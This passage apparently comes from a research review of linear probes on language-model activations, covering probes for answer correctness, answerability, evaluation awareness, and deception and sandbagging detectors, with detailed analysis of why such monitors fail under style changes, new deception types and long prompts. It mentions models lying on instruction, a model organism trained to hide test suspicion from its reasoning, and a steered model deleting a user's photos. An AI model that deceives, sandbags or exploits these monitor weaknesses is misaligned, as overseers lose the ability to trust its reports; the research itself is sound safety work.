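Multiple-choice questions make it easy to separate what is true from what the model answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose.

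The probe that predicted the correct option was more accurate than the model's own answers on every benchmark, in both model families tested. The probe that predicted the model's choice was even more accurate, often above 90%. So the hidden states contained information about both the correct option and the chosen one, which often differed.

Some of the first probe's advantage may come from its training on correct answers to other questions in the same benchmark. The probe could have learned patterns from those answers that the model could not find from a single question. Its accuracy therefore shows how much a linear classifier can extract from the hidden states with the help of those answers, which may be more than the model could use without them.

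### Answers the model has already written

Software can check tool calls, so they are a convenient test of whether a probe can detect a model's mistakes. Yeats and colleagues analyzed probes on tool calls, excluding models that got at least 20% of the requests wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It averaged about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with about 8 billion.

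The researchers divided the errors into two groups to see whether the probes detected errors in general or only particular kinds. One group contained wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and the other contained unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. For many of the models, probes trained on either group had AUROCs above 0.75 when tested on the other. Different kinds of error therefore seem to have something in common in the hidden states, and this was clearer in the larger models.

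Some of these figures are based on few errors. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, got only 66 of its 750 calls wrong (91.2% accuracy), and only about 20 of those would be in the test set.

The mix of errors can also affect the comparison between models. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, while probes on Hermes-3, a version of the same base model with extra training in tool use, had 0.72 to 0.83. Yeats and colleagues see this as consistent with a wider pattern in which probes do worse on models trained in tool use. But 37% of the Llama model's calls had a wrong data type, compared with 5% of Hermes-3's. The Llama model's errors may have been easier to detect because most were of one common kind.

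A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A threshold that caught 90% of the wrong calls also flagged about 34% of the right ones in the 70-billion-parameter models, and 50% to 60% in the smaller ones. If one call in ten were wrong, 1,000 calls from a larger model would produce 90 correct alarms and 306 false ones.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) trained logistic probes on the last token of Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions to predict whether the answers were correct. On held-out questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at layers 8 and 16, 0.70 at layer 24 and 0.74 at layer 32. These differences are well within the margin of error, so correctness was about equally readable at all four layers. Across all 500 questions, the probability the model gave to its own answer being true had an AUROC of 0.79, so the probes don't seem to have found more than the model's output already showed.

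### Before the model answers

*No Answer Needed* tests a difference-of-means probe, applied only to the question, on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It sets aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the probe's layer, and the best layer usually lies between the middle and the end of the network.

The probe has two competitors. One, called an assessor, is a classifier that receives only the text of the question, converted into 3,072 numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The other is the model's own stated confidence, from 0% to 100%. Both the probe and the assessor train only on TriviaQA. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs across the six models:

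| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

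On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models without access to their activations. So on familiar kinds of question, the wording alone predicts success at least as well as the hidden state does. On birth years and cities, however, the probe beat both the assessor and the model's stated confidence for every model. It also did well on simple arithmetic, although the largest model's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.913 against 0.835).

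The probe failed on GSM8K, which *No Answer Needed* describes as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning. Arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the probe transferred well to questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" GSM8K problems take several steps, but the hidden state before the first step still holds some information about whether the final answer will be right, because a direction trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems. Training on TriviaQA doesn't find that direction.

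Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. *No Answer Needed* suggests that directions from narrow datasets may reflect cues specific to those datasets. For example, a probe trained only on Olympic medals could learn which sports or years the model tends to get right.

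Training the TriviaQA direction on about 160 questions gave fairly robust results, and 2,560 questions did as well as the full training set of 48,540. This is much less data than one would expect from the previous section's idealised model, for a weak signal spread among thousands of equally noisy coordinates.

What does the direction measure? Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format, and the questions that got this reply had the lowest scores of all. *No Answer Needed* therefore suggests that the direction may also measure confidence. (These replies counted as incorrect in training, so the probe had some help in finding them. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" label had the same mixture.)

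Individual cases from Mistral 7B also fit this interpretation. Among the model's correct birth years, the probe gave its highest scores to those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and some of its lowest to those of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. The probe could be responding to how familiar the name is. Familiarity predicts success well on questions about people and cities, but would be of little use on a word problem about selling clips to friends.

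### Questions without answers

The SelfAware question set tests whether models recognise the limits of what can be known. It has 2,338 answerable questions, many from existing collections such as TriviaQA, and 1,031 unanswerable ones, which may be subjective, hypothetical or about the future.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a logistic probe on the last token of the prompt separates answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of up to 97.4%, at about layer 15. But the model declines to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals are almost unrelated to whether a question is answerable. A probe trained to predict correct refusals reaches a balanced accuracy of at most 74.1%.

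The scores along the answerability direction give slight evidence against the idea that the model answers the unanswerable questions that look most like answerable ones. Answerable questions average about +1.5, unanswerable ones that the model declines average −1.47, and unanswerable ones that it answers average −1.82. The difference between the last two groups is small, and they overlap heavily, with standard deviations above 1. These are also only correlations, so steering the model along this direction would be a better test of whether the information affects its refusals.

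The 97.4% figure may also overstate how well the model represents answerability. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in style and subject. A probe could separate "What will cities look like in 300 years?" from a trivia question without detecting that the first has no known answer. A stronger test would use pairs of similarly worded questions in which only one has an answer.

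Chauhan used SelfAware for a different label. The probes were the ones trained on whether Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers were correct, and the test was whether they could also grade the model's responses to 500 unanswerable questions:

| Layer | Held-out TriviaQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The layer with the highest AUROC on TriviaQA had the lowest on SelfAware. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from guessing, with an AUROC interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan first ran the test on a compressed version of the model, but the full-precision version gave nearly the same result at layer 32, so compression wasn't the cause.

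"Correct" means something different in the two columns. A correct TriviaQA answer gives the right fact. None of the 500 SelfAware questions has an answer, so a response was correct only if the model didn't make one up, which happened 36 times. A probe that had learned to recognise well-remembered facts would not be expected to give those 36 responses high scores. Training a probe on SelfAware itself didn't help either, but the training data included only 18 correct responses, too few to conclude much from.

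The two SelfAware experiments used closely related Llama models of the same size, but their probes were trained on different labels. The first probe learned to separate two collections of questions, and the second learned to separate right trivia answers from wrong ones. The results therefore need not conflict, even though the first could be read as showing that the model knows which questions have no answer, and the second as showing that it doesn't know when it is making an answer up. Neither result settles whether a probe trained on enough examples of invented answers could detect them.

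## What probes have recovered about deception, test awareness and modes of processing

Researchers can check a model's trivia answers against an answer key, but they have no similar record of when a model was deceiving someone or suspected it was being tested. To label these states, they have told the model to enter the state, taken the label from the question, trained the model to signal the state, or created the state artificially by changing the activations. A probe's accuracy means something different under each method.

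### Deception on request

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to instruct a model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested for strategic deception, where a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on more of the same instructions, because a probe that had learned only the wording of the training instructions should have done badly on the new scenarios. The probe could still have learned something that usually accompanies deception, and deception probes can fail when the text style or data source changes.

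Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, raises the same problem. Telling a model to answer badly produces plenty of examples, but they all contain the instruction, so a probe can score well by detecting it. A probe that relied on the instruction would miss a model that sandbagged unprompted, which is the case an evaluator would worry about.

### Six states from pairs of prompts

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used instructed labels for six states at once. They call these "functional metacognitive states", meaning internal variables that track the model's own situation and not the content of the task. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, but they start with different framings:

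| State | One framing | The other framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually |
| Self-assessed capability | You are a mathematical expert | You are a small model that often makes mistakes |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | This is just a practice problem |
| Computational effort | Answer immediately | Take your time and show your reasoning |
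| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise, factual answer | Explore the topic creatively |

A logistic probe on the last token of the prompt then classified each prompt by framing. The best layer's accuracy, averaged over the six states, was 0.63 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 in one with 14 billion and 1.00 in one with 30 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models represent these states more clearly.

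An accuracy of 1.00 may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than a state of the model. The framings come from fixed templates, so the same phrases appear in the training and test prompts, and a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which phrase came first. The results by layer support this explanation. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer. One layer of attention can carry some information about earlier words to the last token, but it is probably too little computation to set how much effort the model puts into the question.

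Li and colleagues also tested whether the probes had learned shortcuts tied to the training questions, which came from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. They applied the probes without retraining to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Average accuracy was 0.94 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.80 in the 30-billion-parameter one. A probe that relied on features of maths problems would have failed on these questions, so the result is evidence against that kind of shortcut. But the researchers put the same framings before the new questions, so a probe that detected the framings would have transferred just as well.

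Differences in wording don't easily explain some of the results. The smallest model received the same phrases, yet its probes did only a little better than guessing. Perhaps its last token retained little about how the prompt began. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the accuracy for audience expertise rose from 0.64 after the first layer to 0.99 at layer 31, so the difference between the two audiences became easier to read as the model processed the prompt. The model may have been working out what the instruction required. But understanding an instruction isn't the same as being in the state it describes, particularly for a state like "I often make mistakes".

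The six probe directions were close to perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.25, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the states are independent. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. When the researchers instead subtracted the average activations of one framing from those of the other, a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance across the six differences. They interpret this component as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt.

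The results for the two remaining models are weaker than they look. The probes' average accuracy was 1.00 in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 0.74 in Llama-4-Scout. On the original GSM8K and MMLU-Pro questions, every probe accuracy reported for either model is a multiple of one seventh, after rounding, which suggests a test set of only seven prompts. A probe with a true accuracy of about 65% could still get all seven right. Choosing the best layer also inflates a score more when the test set is this small. Guessing independently at each of Llama-4-Scout's 48 layers would very probably give a best score of at least 0.86, so 0.74 is weak evidence that the probes found anything.

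### Steering along the six directions

If a probe has found a state that the model uses, adding the probe's direction to the activations should change the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from the state's name. Li and colleagues added and subtracted each direction while the models solved GSM8K problems. In their main results, steering with the direction for self-assessed capability raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25% to 44%, and steering with the direction for answering immediately made the 30-billion-parameter model's output 28% shorter while its accuracy rose from 81% to 88%.

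Both tests used 16 questions. In the first, the model answered four correctly with the direction subtracted, six without steering and seven with the direction added. In the second, the number of correct answers rose from 13 to 14. In the 30-billion-parameter model, adding the self-assessed capability direction lowered the score by one question.

The drop in length is more convincing because it fits the instruction and amounts to almost 200 words per answer. With 200 questions, the smallest model's answers were also shorter than with no steering, but only by two words.

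Steering towards evaluation awareness had the opposite of the expected effect. Li and colleagues measured this state by how formal and exam-like the answers were, but the 30-billion-parameter model used about twice as many contractions when the direction was added as when it was subtracted (4.9 against 2.4). They attribute this to a mismatch between the direction and the measure of behaviour, but it could also mean that the direction doesn't represent being evaluated. Steering audience expertise had little effect in the models with up to 30 billion parameters, even where the probe was almost perfect, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model can encode something without acting on it.

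They also added all six directions together while the models answered 16 SimpleQA questions. One answer from the 30-billion-parameter model shrank from 739 words to 53 and lost all its hedging. The average length over the 16 questions fell only from 669 words to 636, so such a large drop was not typical.

### Levels of thinking in exam questions

A label can also come from the question itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) took 1,128 questions from two educational datasets that were already labelled by Bloom's taxonomy. Teachers use this taxonomy to sort learning goals into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. With 188 questions at each level, they trained a logistic probe at each layer of four models to predict a question's level from its last token.

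The probes passed 90% accuracy at layer 2 in a Qwen3 model, layer 4 in two Llama-based models and layer 11 in a Gemma model, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When they made mistakes, they mostly chose a neighbouring level. Raimondi and Gabbrielli see this as a sign that the models represent the levels in order, from simple to complex.

Wording could again explain these results. The probes were already well above chance at the earliest layers, which the researchers attribute to the words in the questions. The main exception to the pattern of confusing neighbouring levels was confusion between "apply" and "create", which are three steps apart. The researchers suspect the probes mixed these up because questions at both levels are often commands. However, they report that the hidden states contain more information about the levels than ordinary text-based classifiers capture, so individual words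 may not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

Even a probe that ignored wording would be detecting the kind of question asked. Raimondi and Gabbrielli motivate their study by noting that a correct answer can come from memory or from working through the problem, and that benchmarks don't distinguish the two. The study's labels don't either, because a model could answer a "create" question by reproducing a memorised solution and the label would still be "create". The probe also reads the model before it has written anything. A probe for how the model processes a question would need labels that vary between two passes over the same question.

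### Test awareness without an instruction

Test awareness is a good case for checking whether a probe trained on instructions can detect a state that arises without them. Evaluators want to know when a model suspects a test, because it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. They usually look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but this can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When the UK AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude Opus after an interaction whether it had been a test, the newer version identified 45.5% of tests and the older one 12.5%. Yet the newer version spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

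To label each prompt by whether the model believed it was being evaluated, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal that belief with a section sign (§) in its answers. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models that do this. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. Researchers call a model built to have a particular property for study a model organism.

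The sign mostly worked as intended. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional series, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Adding a sentence saying that the model was not being evaluated cut the rate below 1% on every test set.

However, the sign misses some ways of recognising a test. It tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where that model had suspected the user's intentions (−0.09). The sign appeared in fewer than 7% of cases on tests where the model acted as an agent, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A missing sign is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

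Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign with ten linear probes that they had built on the original model. Four were differences of means between prompts that announced a test and prompts that announced ordinary use, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six were trained on the original model's reasoning, using sentences in which it had mentioned a test. Just before the model began to reason, the best of the ten had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four test sets. These are its results alongside those of a probe built from 16 pairs of announcements:

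| Test set | Best probe, from reasoning | Probe from 16 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with test cues | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Triggers, agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The best probe's median combines good results on two test sets with near-chance results on the other two. Its good result on BBH is doubtful because BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. This leaves WildChat as the only clear success. Donnelly and colleagues also tried 12 neutral directions at the same position, and the 95th percentile of their AUROCs was 0.692, above the best probe's median. The four probes built from announcements had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

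Li and colleagues' evaluation-awareness probe perfectly distinguished announced tests from casual questions in a model of about the same size. The two studies used different models and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But Donnelly and colleagues trained four of their probes on much the same kind of contrast, and those probes did not transfer to cases where the model had to infer from the question that it was being tested. A perfect score on announced tests is therefore poor evidence that a probe would detect a model's unprompted suspicion that it is being tested.

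The failure has several possible explanations. The original model might represent "someone told me this is a test" differently from "this looks like a test". Fine-tuning might have changed the activations enough to make the old probes inaccurate. The sign might also be partly a learned response to exam formats. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model, with the sign as its label, would help to distinguish these explanations. The activations may well contain the information in a direction that none of the ten probes used.

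One result suggests that the probe from 16 prompt pairs had found something relevant. Adding its direction to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. The direction could change whether the model signalled a test, though it couldn't reliably predict when the model would. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness directions also differed in how well they detected and how well they steered.

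### Injected states and what models report

Researchers know when a state is present if they put it there themselves. Ferrara (2026) used this approach in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* to compare a probe with a model's own reports. The state was a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found by comparing descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of states such as fear and sadness.

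Ferrara added this direction to the residual stream while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked the model whether anything had changed. It could reply that it noticed pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. The wording of the steered answer might reveal the state, so as a control the model also read the same transcript without the direction added.

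The models almost never reported pain. Ferrara tested three setups using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trying three wordings of the question and four strengths of the direction, for a total of 36 combinations with 120 trials each. Thirty-five combinations produced no reports of pain. The other produced four, but the text alone had produced three. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

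By contrast, a linear probe on the last token before the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. When the probe had only the altered text, its accuracy was 58% to 77%. So the information had reached the place where the model formed its reply, and most of it didn't come from the wording of the earlier answer.

This success is compatible with the failure of the test-awareness probes. Ferrara trained the probe on labelled examples of the injected states. Each example of a state contained the same added vector, so the task was about as easy as it can get for a linear probe. A state that arises on its own may not have the same direction every time.

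The direction also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. The ranges cover the model with and without an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained to stop the model from denying that it has feelings.

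Ferrara kept the direction on during both the question and the reply, in case the models had failed to report pain because it was off when they replied. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of reports, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that the prompt presented as someone else's writing. The direction seems to have affected the model's judgements in general, so its reports of pain were not evidence that it could recognise its own state.

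In 6 of 20 comparisons involving sadness and fear, however, the steered models named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when judging the neutral passage. The strongest case was Qwen2.5-7B, which named fear 37.2% of the time when describing itself and 7.5% of the time when judging the passage.

The name "pain" may also be part of the problem. When Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B and had it complete the words "I feel:", none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. Under the pain direction, at about the original strength, nine out of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". Sadness might have been a reasonable description of this state. But at that strength, the three models without the extra training on feelings reported no change 78% to 100% of the time, which would be wrong whatever the state was called.

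These results matter for anyone who uses a model's reports of its internal states to assess its welfare or monitor it for dangerous behaviour. A probe can read a state that affects the model's behaviour but doesn't appear in its report, so a report of no change isn't evidence enough that the state is unchanged. For the same reason, researchers can't safely label a probe's training data by asking the model what state it is in. Ferrara also cites a finding by Martorell and Bianchi that asking a model to rate its state shifts that state.

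Training can make the reports more accurate, but only for states in the training data. With a new adapter trained to report injected states, the models named the correct state on every held-out task. When Ferrara trained such an adapter on six directions and tested it on five new ones, it named the new states correctly in 0% to 6% of Qwen2.5-7B's trials. It always reported sadness as pain, because pain was the closest direction it had learned. Similarly, the truth probes had only two labels, so they classified statements about invented cities as true or false.

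## How to tell whether a probe reads the state it is named after

A probe is named after the labels in its training data, but it can score well without detecting the state those labels describe. It may have memorised its examples, or learned something that merely correlates with the state. The test may also be so easy that an arbitrary direction would score well. Researchers have tests for each of these explanations, and deception probes have failed many of them, even though their published AUROCs are often above 0.95.

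### Memorised and lucky scores

A linear probe can fit even random labels. Testing it on new examples usually reveals this, but not if the same items, such as cities, appear in both the training and test sentences, because the probe may have memorised each item's label.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this effect. A control task gives each recurring item, such as a city, a random label that stays the same throughout the data. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the items. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

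$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 55% accurate on random ones, its selectivity is 40 points. If it is 90% accurate on the random labels, it could have learned almost any labels, and its 95% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) explains that this comparison is meant to separate the probe's capacity from the representation's content.

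Shuffling the labels is a simpler check, and it also works when no items recur. The researcher assigns the existing labels to the examples at random, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and records the score. Doing this many times shows how high a score can get by luck. For example, the test set for the tool-calling model watt-tool-70B had about 20 wrong calls and 205 right ones. With a useless detector, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of

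$$\sqrt{\frac{20 + 205 + 1}{12 \times 20 \times 205}} \approx 0.07$$

so about one shuffled run in twenty would score above 0.61, even at a single layer. If the shuffled runs average well above 0.5, the procedure has a leak, such as choosing the layer on the test data.

A probe that passes both checks has found a real pattern linking the hidden states to the labels, but that pattern may not reflect the state the probe is named after. For example, a "deception" probe that detected the word "deceptive" in the prompt would easily pass both checks.

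### Random directions

An untrained direction can also score well if the two classes differ in many ways. Asad and colleagues' deception probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.75 to 0.87. The probes could detect deception when a model was assessing a response, but the researchers found no evidence that the signal was active while the models were generating the responses. The results therefore don't establish that the models recognised the deception as they wrote.

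Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used random directions to find out what a lie detector was responding to. Their data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open-weight models wrote. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. The detector was a difference of means between deceptive and honest roles the model had played. Its AUROC was 0.912 on Llama-3.3-70B's answers.

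The researchers then scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs reached as high as 0.926. Random directions do so well here because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. The activations probably differ along many directions between denying knowledge and claiming it, so a random direction often detects the difference.

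To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.721, within the range of the random directions, which now extended to 0.733. Another detector, built only from roles about having or denying knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset but also 95% of the honest denials.

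A third direction did better. It came from comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama, above the random range. It was also above the range in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and barely above it in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The questions still differ, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

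Random vectors are a fairly weak comparison because they have nothing to do with how the model behaves. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also built detectors from randomly chosen roles. Their role-play detector averaged 0.916 across datasets, while 97.5% of the random-role detectors averaged below 0.828. On the dataset of denials, it again did not stand out, scoring 0.912 when random-role detectors reached 0.938.

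### Changes of style

A probe may also depend on features of the text that have nothing to do with deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had four Gemma 3 models answer factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. Probes on the last token of the answer had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or Shakespeare:

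| Model size | Plain answers | Average over eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

Kumar suggests that the largest model did worst because it follows style instructions most faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

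Kumar attributes the original probe's fragility to narrow training data, but in the largest model, changing the layer the probe read seems to have mattered more. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. In the largest model, the average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983, compared with 0.485 for the original probe. But the new probe read layer 34, while the original read layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921, so the extra styles added only 0.062. The gain in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.063. The extra styles helped more with sarcasm, where the largest model's AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

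It isn't clear that either probe detects lying. The models may have given the right answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where they were instructed to give a false one. Kumar compared these failed lies with successful ones in two of the models, and the probe separated both from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000). It was therefore detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer was false. Training on more styles may only have made it better at detecting the instruction.

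### Different kinds of deception

Changing the kind of deception does more damage. Kumar also used a role-play dataset and MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives without pressure. These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
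| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Several of these scores are below 0.5, and choosing a better layer doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Kumar retrained the probes at the best layer for the new dataset, the average AUROC on other datasets fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574. (The six scores off the diagonal of the table average only 0.42, so the two analyses must have differed in some other way.)

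Kumar concludes that deception has no single direction, partly because the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That argument is weak, because the direction with the most variance need not be the best one for detecting deception. The full probe is also a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence that no one direction works for every kind of deception.

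Other studies found similar drops. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on new examples from that dataset and 0.732 on the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five deception probes on unfamiliar data and got AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught only 2% to 8% of the deceptive ones.

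One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes, trained on contrasting instructions, ranked the false denials of knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.936. But at the threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started from the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the model repeats simple facts after a prompt to be honest or deceptive. With the original pair of prompts, a probe on Gemma 2 9B averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with individual scores from 0.374 to 0.984.

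Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. But a probe that detected whatever its two prompts contrasted would give the same result.

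One example shows how the contrast can go wrong. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, and it also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A probe trained on a prompt about overt lies classified the Boeing answer correctly.

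Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and white lies. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On a part of MASK where the model lies about facts it knows, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, and on sandbagging it rose from 0.518 to 0.657.

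The 0.797 is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe on the same data they used to score it. To check for luck, they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it was again the best 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds. So targeting helps, but a user has to know which kind of deception to look for, and an AUROC of 0.697 is low for a monitor.

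Another response is to restrict the probe to a few directions that are likely to generalise. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. To find the best result this training data allowed, they first used labels from the new datasets to select the most useful of the top 100 principal components, but still trained the probe's weights on role-play alone. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to one trained on the new data. The role-play examples therefore contained a usable signal, but the ordinary probe had put its weight on other directions.

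A real monitor wouldn't have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to choose the components instead. It read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components with the top rating in two runs:

| Test set | All activations | Chosen by a language model | Chosen with test labels |
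|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. Sandbagging differed most from the training data and improved least. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

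### Long prompts in deployment

A probe can also fail in use because the inputs are longer than those it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify prompts and not deception, but they provide unusually detailed evidence about distribution shift in a commercial system. Google's test set included ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and attacks placed before, after or inside long stretches of code:

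| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training data | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

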